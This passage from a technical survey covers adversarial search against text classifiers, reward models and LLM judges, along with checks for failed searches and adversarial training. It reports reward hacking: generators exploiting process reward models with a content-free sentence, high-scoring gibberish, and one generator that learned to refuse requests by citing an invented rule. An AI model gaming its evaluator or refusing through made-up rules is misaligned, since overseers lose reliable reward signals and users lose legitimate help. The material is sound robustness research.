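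Every method also needs the same amount of tuning, on texts that aren't part of the final test. *VGAS* tuned its new method on a validation set but ran the others at their published defaults, which favours the new method. The most important settings to tune are the learning rate and temperature for gradient estimators, and the shortlist length for swap searches. The permitted edits, list of replacements and penalties should also be the same for all methods, as far as their designs allow.

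Comparisons need several seeds because one lucky start can change a result by more than the difference between two estimators. They should report the results for every seed, along with the spread. If the aim is to find a single error, a method can use restarts, but these must count towards its compute budget. For example, suppose one method succeeds in 50% of runs, and another succeeds in 30% with a third of the compute per run. Three runs of the second method use the same compute as one run of the first and succeed at least once 66% of the time, so the second method is the better choice.

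Finally, the loss has to be computed on real tokens, after they have been joined into a string and split again with the evaluator's tokeniser. People, or at least a second evaluator that the search didn't use, should then check whether the first evaluator was wrong.

### Choosing a method

When the evaluator's scores are available but its weights are not, trial and error over a short list of replacements is a good start for a single text. Ranking the words by importance first suits cases where few queries are allowed, and a greedy or beam search makes better use of a large number of queries. The score-function estimator is more attractive when there are enough texts to justify training a generator. It should use leave-one-out baselines and choose from hundreds of candidates per position instead of the full vocabulary. If the evaluator returns only labels, the practical option is to optimise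 texts against a similar model and transfer them, as GBDA did with GPT-2.

When the model's weights are available, the choice depends on how well the gradient at one token predicts the effect of switching to another. A test that takes little compute is to calculate the coordinate gradient once, then compare the true losses of the 100 best-ranked swaps with those of 100 random ones. If the best-ranked swaps are much better, the gradient is worth following. If they are hardly better, as with the retriever Contriever, most of the compute should go to testing edits from other sources, such as a language model's predictions.

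For a short text, or a long one that needs only a few edits, a swap search with a shortlist is the safest choice because it checks the true loss of each change before accepting it. ADAPT's results on feature visualisation suggest combining this search with beam search. As the text grows, the gradient saves more evaluations but score-function estimates get noisier, so a search that relies on those estimates should edit only a few chosen words.

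If many tokens have to change together, straight-through or a relaxation can adjust all of them in one step. Straight-through is the better first choice when the evaluator gives odd results on mixtures of tokens. A relaxation is reasonable when rounding changes the loss little, which can be checked every few steps by comparing the loss of the mixture with that of the rounded text. A wide gap is a reason to lower the temperature or switch to straight-through. With either method, it helps to sample discrete texts throughout the run and keep the best one, since the final distribution may not contain it.

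## What have optimised texts revealed about reward models and judges?

Companies use scores from reward models and judges to train language models, so errors in these scores can change how the trained model writes. The search methods are the same as for classifiers, but the scores take more varied forms, and gradients are much harder to compute for some forms than for others.

### What can be differentiated?

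A reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs one number, the reward. A search can differentiate it in the same way as a classifier's logit. Developers train the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns two rewards into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

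The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so a reward of 20 is meaningful only when compared with the rewards of other answers.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually to a mathematics problem, given the question and the text so far. Optimising a whole solution requires combining the step scores into a single number. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used two rules. Skywork's models estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so they took the last step's score. Qwen's model is meant to detect the first error, so they took the lowest score of any step.

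The last step's score is as easy to differentiate as an ordinary reward, but the minimum is harder. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.25. The gradient of the minimum depends only on the second step, so following it could raise that step to 0.5 but lower the third to 0.15, which would reduce the reward. These models read from left to right, so text added after the lowest-scoring step can't change that step's score and therefore can't raise the minimum.

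A judge writes its verdict in words, but it computes a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, express a yes-or-no verdict as the logit for "No" minus the logit for "Yes", which is a smooth function of the input. For judges that give marks from 0 to 9, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the expected mark,

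s = Σ x · p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of mark x. If a judge gives 6 with probability 0.6 and 7 with probability 0.4, the expected mark is 6.4. An edit that changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45 raises it to 6.45, while the most likely written mark is still 6. The expected mark therefore registers small improvements that the written mark hides.

Some judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, describe this as two draws: the judge samples a reasoning text z, then samples a verdict given z. Let v(z) be the probability of a favourable verdict after reasoning z. The overall probability is the average of v(z) over everything the judge might write, and its gradient is the average of

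∇v(z) + v(z) · ∇log P(z).

For a judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, a backward pass with the reasoning held fixed gives only part of the gradient. It omits the score-function term, which accounts for how an edit to the text changes the reasoning. Leaving this term out biases the gradient, and including it adds noise that grows with the length of the reasoning. The strongest judge in Liu and colleagues' comparison of reasoning lengths wrote 982 tokens per verdict on average. It is usually simpler to treat such a judge as a black box.

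If a judge returns only a written verdict, the searcher has to use score-based methods. Asking the judge the same question several times recovers some detail if it samples its answers. Twenty verdicts give an estimate of the probability of a "yes" with a standard error of at most 0.11, but require twenty times as many queries.

### Scoring every possible one-token answer

Optimising a one-token answer doesn't require a gradient estimator. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This took about 128,000 or 256,000 evaluations per model, depending on vocabulary size. The ranking is exact, so any strange result comes from the reward model rather than the search.

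The rankings differed sharply between models, even those from the same developer. The models overvalued common tokens and gave systematically low scores to some references to identity groups, such as "Black people" and "Jews". Christian and colleagues suggest that the low scores may be a side effect of training the models to penalise harmful answers. They found similar biases when they used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to search longer answers.

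### Raising the score of a flawed solution

Tiwari and colleagues searched for short token sequences that raise a process reward model's score for solutions with faulty reasoning. They used Gumbel-softmax with an entropy penalty, which they strengthened a thousandfold over 1,000 steps. They optimised one sequence on eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, then added it to eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2025.

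| Model | Solutions | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | used in search | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork-1.5B | new | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | used in search | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Skywork-7B | new | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | used in search | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
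| Qwen-7B | new | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

With 100 added tokens, the smallest model rated the flawed solutions as almost certain to succeed. The effect was almost as strong on the new problems, so the sequence exploits something general about the model rather than a quirk of eight solutions. The sequence consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words from mathematical prose, such as "therefore". Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the model responds more to the style of a proof than to its logic.

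On the same model, restricting the search to real tokens limited the gain in reward. The researchers raised the reward substantially by optimising a single embedding that did not have to match a token, but the best single real token they found raised it only from 0.237 to 0.289.

Skywork-7B reached at most 0.352 on the solutions used in the search. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as partial robustness due to the model's greater size. The evidence is thin because it comes from one random seed and eight solutions, and because a relaxation that works on one model may need different settings on another.

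### Does the minimum protect Qwen's model?

Qwen's reward fell from 0.658 to 0.437 when the search added 100 tokens. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that taking the minimum of the step scores protects the model, because raising one step's score lowers others, but a failed search would explain the figures at least as well. Adding one token cut the average reward to 0.355, although the search could choose any token in the vocabulary. At least one of the roughly 150,000 tokens, such as a line break, would very probably have left the scores almost unchanged, so the search seems to have missed better options. Trying every token on all eight solutions would take about 1.2 million evaluations, which is feasible for a model of this size and would settle whether the search failed in the one-token case.

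The comparison with Skywork's models doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum either. For Skywork, the researchers added the tokens after the solution, where the model computes the only score that counts. For Qwen, they had to put the tokens between the question and the solution, and one sequence had to improve every low-scoring step in eight solutions. The models also had different training goals. On the new solutions, Qwen's average fell by 0.042, a third of the drop if one solution in eight went from 1 to 0.

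Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO, a group-based policy-gradient method for reinforcement learning, to train a small language model on the AIME 2024 problems with Qwen's score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 while the accuracy of the answers fell to zero. The language model had learned to reply to every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which contains no error and therefore no step with a low score.

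The minimum therefore didn't make Qwen's model robust. It may still make attacks by token search difficult, because the search had to keep the flawed steps and get the model to accept them. A generator that writes the whole answer can leave those steps out.

Training against Skywork-1.5B failed in a different way. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what had raised the reward, the researchers had another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average reward was 0.246 for the untrained generator, 0.641 for the trained one, and 0.472 for the trained one's solutions after rewording. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, because so few answers were right. Rewording ordinary solutions changed Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average,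 so a test on ordinary text would have suggested that style hardly mattered.

### Meaningless text with a high reward

Even the optimised tokens in *Reward Under Attack* looked like fragments of mathematics. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model would give a high score to text that any reader would recognise as meaningless. Their main target was an eight-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better answer. They trained a generator by reinforcement learning, using only the reward model's scores, in two versions that both allowed text outside natural language.

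Each version produced eight texts for each of 100 prompts. The average reward was 33.64 for the first version and 43.78 for the second, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's answers. In the first version, 97.6% of the texts outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, and in the second, all 800 did. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first version's average lead of about 16 points corresponds to odds of about ten million to one that people would prefer the gibberish to GPT-5's answer.

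Random strings of tokens averaged −3.42, so the model doesn't reward gibberish in general, only particular patterns that the search had to find. In the second version, the average reward before training was −18.15, and only about 1% of the texts beat the GPT-5 answers. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a reward model built from Qwen3 and got averages of 16.86 and 14.81, against 8.12 for GPT-5.

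A reward model or judge can do well on benchmarks despite all of this, because benchmarks compare answers that people or language models wrote in the normal way. Training on such pairs determines how the model ranks ordinary answers, but does not constrain its scores for other texts.

A weaker search could easily have missed these texts. In the first version, texts cut to 1,792 tokens had an average reward of about 7, while the full 2,048-token texts scored over 30. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had earlier used a faster variant of GCG to optimise 133-token texts against a different reward model. The best text it found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary samples from a language model. The two studies used different reward models, text lengths and methods, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

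### When people check the judge

Human labels show whether an optimised text has achieved its aim or only fooled the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) applied this check to judges that decide whether a language model's response is harmful. The study collected 6,642 human labels for responses that several search methods had produced and an automatic judge had counted as successes. People agreed with that judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%.

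The study also tracked how results changed as the searches went on. Human raters rated later texts as successful about as often as earlier ones, and judges' scores didn't rise consistently either. However, the raters saw only responses that had passed the first judge. If early attempts failed more often, this filter removed many of those failures and made the early stages look better than they were. The result therefore shows that later responses that passed the first judge were no more likely to be genuine successes than earlier ones, but it doesn't show that optimisation achieved nothing.

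Li and colleagues also report that several widely used models, when judging mathematical answers, often accept short replies that contain no solution.

### Reward over-optimisation

When a generator trains against a learned reward, its score can keep rising after the quality of its answers has begun to fall. This is called reward over-optimisation. Measuring it with human raters would be expensive, so researchers usually use a large "gold" model instead. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller reward model learns from the labels, and a generator trains against the smaller model. The gold model then scores the generator's answers.

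The standard result comes from experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe it in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gold reward first rises in proportion to √K, where K is the generator's KL divergence from its original version, and later stalls or falls. The square root can be explained by assuming that the rewards of the original generator's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Raising their average by δ then requires a divergence of δ²/(2σ²), so a divergence of K gives a gain of σ√(2K), and doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

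Aouad and colleagues add a limit that depends on the number of comparisons, M, available to train the reward model. In their simplified model the true gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't help, because the data contain no more information about which answers are better. The logarithm grows slowly. With p = 1, raising M from 10,000 to a million increases this limit by only 21%. The formula assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, but curves of this shape fitted the researchers' experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely.

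A more accurate evaluator isn't always better to train against. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason first with judges that answer directly, on pairs of short stories. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the direct judges produced the better model in seven of eight matched comparisons. In the four-billion-parameter case, the model trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a gold-model rating of 803 and then fell to 501, whereas the one trained with the direct judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

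Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold model. Generators trained against direct judges eventually earned nearly the maximum mark from the training judge while their gold marks collapsed, and using larger judges only delayed the collapse. Generators trained against reasoning judges earned high marks from both the training judge and the gold model. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one of the best-scoring generators had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented rule against them and declare the refusal correct. The gold model is also a learned evaluator, and it too wrongly gave these answers high marks.

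### Which errors would ordinary training find?

Two weaknesses can lead a reward model to score a bad answer highly. First, the text may be far from the training data, like Zhang and colleagues' gibberish, so the model has not been trained to score it. Second, plausible text may exploit a preference the model learned. For example, people often prefer longer answers because they cover more, and the model may learn to reward length itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists wordiness, flattery and fabricated reasoning among the strategies that exploit such preferences. Readers dismiss gibberish at once, but they may share the preference for long, flattering answers.

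Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training would ever reach the gibberish. The main argument that it wouldn't concerns the penalty on KL divergence. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers usually maximise

average reward − β · (KL divergence from the original model),

because a generator that maximises the reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The best possible generator under this objective gives each text x a probability proportional to

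π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β),

where π₀(x) is its probability under the original model. It follows that no text can become more than e^((r(x) − r̄)/β) times as likely as before, where r̄ is the original model's average reward. For rewards of 0 or 1, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives the limit as e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

That factor is tiny compared with the improbability of most optimised strings. The best text in Kwa and colleagues' search had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2, and its reward was 1.9 above the average. Training would make that text common only if β were below 1.9/1,340, or about 0.0014. Kwa and colleagues calculate that a generator writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35. Its average reward would rise by about 0.02. Generating about 1.7 million ordinary answers to each prompt and keeping the best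 one would produce the same divergence.

Even without a penalty, a generator learns only from texts it samples. Li and colleagues point out that gradient-based searches tend to produce strings with a perplexity of a million or more, so each token has, on average, a one-in-a-million chance or less. A 20-token string with a perplexity of a million has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰, so a generator would practically never sample it.

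The counterargument is that training moves in small steps, and each step changes which texts are likely. Many projects also leave out the penalty. Liu and colleagues did so because it brought no improvement, and when they tested it with direct judges, it didn't prevent the collapse in gold marks. Short trials can also be misleading. With reasoning judges, their generators' gold marks rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, apparently when the generators learned a trick.

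In theory, optimisation can also fail at very low KL divergence. Suppose that, under the original model, rewards above t occur with probability 1/t³. A generator can raise its average reward by about 1 if it produces such texts with probability 1/t. At t = 1,000, this requires a KL divergence of only about 0.014, and the requirement shrinks towards zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the rewards are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. If the probability falls as e^(−t) instead, the same gain requires a divergence of about 1 however large t is. In Kwa and colleagues' experiments, the rewards of ordinary samples looked roughly normal, so the KL penalty should have worked. Zhang and colleagues' extreme scores don't contradict this, because the penalty's effectiveness depends on how often the original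 model would produce such texts.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that reinforcement learning can turn low-scoring gibberish into high-scoring gibberish. The generator was trained without a KL penalty and its texts were already meaningless at the start, so the experiment doesn't show that training would push a generator from normal prose into gibberish.

Ordinary training has mostly found simple errors. In Li and colleagues' training runs on mathematics problems, 88% of the wrong answers that the unprotected judge accepted were empty. An empty answer is unlike almost anything in a judge's training data, but a generator can produce one by stopping at the first token. Tiwari and colleagues' single sentence and the refusals in Liu and colleagues' study were also easy to sample and obviously bad answers. Whether training finds an error therefore seems to depend less on how strange the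 text is to the evaluator than on how likely the generator is to write it. To predict which errors a training run will exploit, one should search among texts that the generator is reasonably likely to produce. A search for the worst error of any kind should drop that restriction.

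## How can a robust evaluator be told from a failed search?

When a search finds no errors, the evaluator may make none on the permitted texts, or the search may have missed them because its gradient estimates were biased or noisy or it ran out of compute. The two cases are easy to confuse. The Qwen process reward model appeared robust to optimised tokens, but when Tiwari and colleagues trained a generator against it, the reward reached 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero.

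An evaluator is robust if no permitted text fools it. One counterexample disproves robustness, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, and failed random searches are especially weak evidence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

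Most methods for judging a failed search come from work on image classifiers. Researchers have proposed hundreds of "defences", changes meant to make a classifier resist attack, and stronger searches later broke most of the published ones.

### Gradient masking

An evaluator masks its gradient when it has errors but the gradient gives no useful direction towards them. A saturated classifier is the simplest case. Suppose a spam filter gives the correct label a logit 4 higher than the wrong one. Softmax turns this lead into a probability of 0.982, whose derivative with respect to the lead is 0.018. Multiplying all the filter's logits by ten doesn't change their order, so every text keeps its label and every error remains. But the lead is now 40, the probability is about 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the derivative with respect to the original lead is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic the probability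 rounds to exactly 1, and the computed gradient is zero.

Testing real swaps doesn't help here. A swap that cuts the original lead from 4 to 2 is excellent progress, but the probability still rounds to 1, so the loss doesn't change. The rounded probability changes only when the original lead falls below about 1.7.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image defences from one year of a leading machine-learning conference. Seven owed their apparent robustness to unusable gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The researchers found three causes, all of which can occur with text:

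- A step in the computation has no useful derivative. A spam filter that corrects spelling before it classifies would be an example.
- The evaluator is random, so one run gives a poor estimate of the gradient. Judges that sample their verdicts have this problem.
- The gradient passes through so many stages of computation that it shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous.

Athalye and colleagues handled a step without a derivative by running it normally in the forward pass and replacing it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the step barely changes its input, the approximation can return the input unchanged, which makes the method the straight-through estimator. Using the approximation in both passes was much less effective or failed completely. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs.

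Randomness in an evaluator can also make its loss surface look rougher. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots the loss of a recent image defence and finds a spiky surface with many local minima. The surface is much smoother when the defence's random preprocessing is held fixed, although one significant local minimum remains.

### Seven checks on a failed search

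The easiest check to start with is replacing the probability in the loss with the logit margin. In the spam filter, the margin's gradient is ten times the original one, so the ranking of swaps doesn't change. If the search now succeeds, saturation was keeping it from finding the evaluator's errors. If it still fails, the cause lies elsewhere. A searcher who sees only a probability p can use log(p/(1 − p)), which equals the logit margin, as long as the evaluator hasn't rounded p to 1.

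If the search used a relaxation, the next step is to compare the loss of the mixture with the loss of the rounded text. If the loss is low for the mixture but high for the text, the search failed because of the discretisation gap, and the failure provides little evidence about how the evaluator handles real texts. If both losses are high, either the optimiser got stuck or the evaluator is robust even to mixtures.

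The third check, which also helps in choosing a method, compares estimated with exact changes in loss on a sample of swaps. If they are uncorrelated, the gradient gives no information at this text, and a search that uses only scores will do at least as well. A clear correlation means the gradient works, so the failure needs another explanation. Repeating the comparison at several points in the search is useful because an evaluator may saturate on the original text but not on a half-edited one. Ordinary evaluators also give imperfect rankings, so the result is a matter of degree. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes several measures of the extent of masking in image classifiers.

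The fourth check is to run more steps and restarts. If success is still rising when the budget runs out, the search was unfinished. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked a retriever before and after training it to resist random typing errors. Training appeared to reduce the success rate much more when each attack could try about 8,000 candidate texts than when it could try about 131,000.

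If success levels off, one can also remove the limit on edits. An unlimited search could replace a negative review with a glowing one, which any working sentiment classifier would label positive, so a search that still fails is broken. Athalye and colleagues use the same test for images, where any attack allowed unlimited changes should always succeed.

Fifth, random edits and a gradient-free search should be run with the same budget as the gradient-based attack. On images, an attack that uses the gradient should never do worse than one that doesn't, so worse results are a strong sign of gradient masking. They are weaker evidence on text, because testing real swaps often beats following the linear estimate even on ordinary classifiers. Any error either baseline finds proves the evaluator isn't robust.

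If random text fails to fool an evaluator, that is only weak evidence that the evaluator is robust. Zhang and colleagues gave their top-ranked Skywork reward model strings of 2,048 random tokens, and none outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. On the reward model built from Qwen3, 1% did. But between 93% and 100% of the texts from their trained generators outscored GPT-5's answers.

The sixth check is to try texts that fooled another model. If they fool this one, it has errors that the direct search missed. The other model can be a substitute trained on the evaluator's answers, since the substitute's gradients may be usable even when the evaluator's aren't. If the texts don't fool the evaluator, that is only weak evidence that it is robust, because different models often have different weaknesses. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found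 that such texts transferred only weakly to one leading reward model and not at all between two others from the same company.

### Planting a known weakness

The seventh check takes the most work, but it is the only one that tests the search on an evaluator known to have errors. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed it for image classifiers:

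1. Make many altered copies of an image, some well within the permitted amount of change and others exactly at the limit.
2. Keep every layer of the classifier except the last, and train a new last layer that separates the two groups perfectly. Each copy at the limit is now a successful attack on the original image.
3. Run the original search on this modified classifier.
4. Make about the same number of random attempts, to measure how hard the test is.

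If the search fails, it is too weak to show that the original classifier is robust. Keeping the earlier layers matters because they may mask the gradient. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new logits to the original range, since very large or small logits can by themselves defeat a weak attack.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of thirteen defences, and eleven failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two.

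For text, one could retrain the last layer of a spam filter so that a certain word makes it pass any email. Suppose the word works at any of 20 positions and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Then 20 of the million possible swaps succeed, and a thousand random tries have a 2% chance of finding one. A gradient-guided search with the same number of tries should do far better. The weakness mustn't be too well hidden, though. If it requires five exact words and having only four of them doesn't change the score, no practical search would find it, and failure would prove nothing about the method.

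Passing these checks doesn't prove that an evaluator is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) present a defence that masks gradients but shows none of the five standard warning signs that researchers commonly check to rule out masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend designing new attacks for each defence, as an attacker who knew how it worked would.

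### What counts as a success?

A search can also appear to succeed when it hasn't, because the edited text may no longer deserve its original label.

One solution is to design the task so that the edits can't change the correct label. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, did this with two artificial tasks. In one, the classifier has to decide whether two passwords match and is told to ignore anything after the second. The search can add text only after the second password, so the correct answer stays the same. For spam and film reviews, Howe and colleagues added a short string of tokens to the original text and checked a random sample by hand. In one example, an automated notice about a failed download still wasn't spam after the search appended "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" and a few more tokens.

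When the search rewrites the text itself, people need to label the results. They should see original and edited texts in random order, without the evaluator's answers. They need to label the originals too, because people don't always agree with the official labels for those.

Such checks can greatly reduce a reported success rate. TextGrad's rate on short film reviews falls from 93.5% to about 41% when we count only the 43.5% of successes that annotators thought had kept their label. The same calculation lowers the rate for Roth and colleagues' paraphraser on financial news from 88.1% to about 52%. Both adjusted rates are rough estimates from small samples.

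Because reward models have no labels to check, Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reward model and a better judge rank two answers in opposite orders. This can happen by chance if the answers are nearly the same, so they added a stricter test for experiments with a gold model, which stands in for human preferences. The attacked model must rate the answer above the average for ordinary answers, while the gold model must rate it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average.

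On new prompts, the stricter test reduced TextFooler's success rate from 18.8% to zero, and that of a generator trained for too long on the reward model from 7.6% to 1.3%. The success rate of Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues' own method, stayed at 100%. Adv-RM trains a generator to write answers that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly.

For three leading reward models, they compared human judgements with those of two language models.

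| Reward model | Search | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Skywork 27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | TextFooler | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| Nemotron 340B | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |

DeepSeek-R1 counted two to three times as many TextFooler successes as people did, while Llama 405B missed most of Adv-RM's successes against Llama-Nemotron. The human figures come from only 50 examples per method, but these gaps are too wide to be due to chance. A language model can therefore help to screen results, but its judgements shouldn't be treated as final.

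The edited text's tokens must also stay the same when converted to a string and back, since the evaluator's tokeniser may split the string differently. A search can ensure this by discarding any candidate whose tokens change. Zhang and colleagues converted text this way every time they scored it, even during training, so their high-scoring gibberish exists as ordinary strings. However, one printed example consists largely of a repeated reserved control marker. Some services may remove such markers from users' text, so the only complete test is to submit the string as a user would.

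### Size, compute and success

Howe and colleagues measured how a search's success depends on the classifier's size and the compute available to each side. They trained classifiers on 20,000 examples each, using two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). On unedited text, every model was at least 98% accurate on spam and at least 86% accurate on IMDB film reviews.

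The main attack was GCG, which optimised ten tokens near the end of the input separately for each text. At every step it used the gradient to shortlist 256 replacements per position and tested 128 swaps. Texts that the classifier had originally mislabelled were excluded.

Larger models weren't consistently more robust. On film reviews, ten steps of GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews, but not on spam.

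The effect of the attacker's compute was much more regular. If ρ is the success rate and κ is the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

ρ/(1 − ρ) = c · κᵃ,

where c and a depend on the model, the task and the attack. The odds of success therefore grow as a power of compute. If a is 1, an attack that succeeds 2% of the time would succeed 50% of the time with 49 times the compute. A low success rate at one budget is thus a poor measure of robustness, and a curve over several budgets is much more informative. The curve can also mislead if the search is a poor one, because a stronger method may start from a higher rate or climb faster.

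### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the errors found by a search to improve the evaluator. Let w be the evaluator's weights, A(x) the permitted edits of text x, and E the evaluator's error on a text whose correct label is y. The aim is to find

min over w of the average of [ max over x′ in A(x) of E(x′, y; w) ].

The inner maximisation is a search for the most damaging edit, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. In practice the two alternate. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current classifier on 200 texts and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from clean examples and the pool, with recent and damaging attacks more likely to be chosen. They increased the attack from 8 to 64 steps over the rounds, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped finding new errors for the classifier to learn from.

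On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unedited text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach the same robustness.

A low success rate for GCG could mean that training had taught the classifier to mask its gradients. Howe and colleagues found that training on GCG's texts also made classifiers of every size more resistant to BEAST, a beam search that doesn't use gradients. This is evidence against masking, though BEAST is a weaker attack than GCG. Training Pythia models on random strings gave them only limited protection against GCG. Its success rate against the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and the larger models gained less protection.

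Moving the added tokens exposed a bigger gap in the classifiers' robustness. The classifiers had trained on attacks near the end of the input. When the tokens came nine-tenths of the way through the text instead, the larger models kept most of their protection, but on some tasks the small ones gained little from the training. When the tokens came before the text, no Pythia model was reliably protected on spam. The classifiers had evidently learned something about where attacks occur as well as how to ignore them, so testing only the original position would have made them look robust.

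The attacker also has the advantage when both sides use more compute. At a fixed model size, each time the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to keep a 2% success rate. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence might eventually require less compute than attack. Their adversarially trained classifiers had at most about 12 billion parameters, so this suggestion extrapolates far beyond the models they tested.

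### Retraining reward models

Bukharin and colleagues applied the same alternation to reward models. Their search starts with two reward models, R₁ and R₂, trained on the same data in a different random order. A generator then learns by reinforcement learning, with leave-one-out baselines, to maximise

R₁(x) − λ · R₂(x),

provided that R₁ gives the answer x more than the average reward for an ordinary answer. The reasoning is that an answer which only one of the models likes probably exploits a quirk of that model. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With equal weights, the generator could do well by finding answers that both models liked to different degrees, and the strict success rate in training fell from 93% to 16%.

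The method found strange biases in leading reward models. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation.

For retraining, each of these answers is paired with an ordinary answer and automatically labelled the worse of the two. About 1,000 of these preference pairs are added to the original data, a new reward model is trained from scratch, and the search begins again. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. Adding many more pairs made the final generators worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks.

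Retraining had little effect on ordinary accuracy. The overall score on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, with accuracy on simple chat falling from 97.2% to 96.1% and accuracy on hard chat rising from 61.2% to 64.0%. The main benefit was that language models trained against the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against the old one. In the experiments with a gold model, their best quality was only slightly higher. The process took three times the compute of ordinary training.

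Bukharin and colleagues tested the retrained reward models only by repeating their own attack. The attack's failure shows that retraining had fixed the errors this attack could find. The attack can't find an answer that fools both reward models equally, so it would miss errors that the two models share, and retraining would not fix them.

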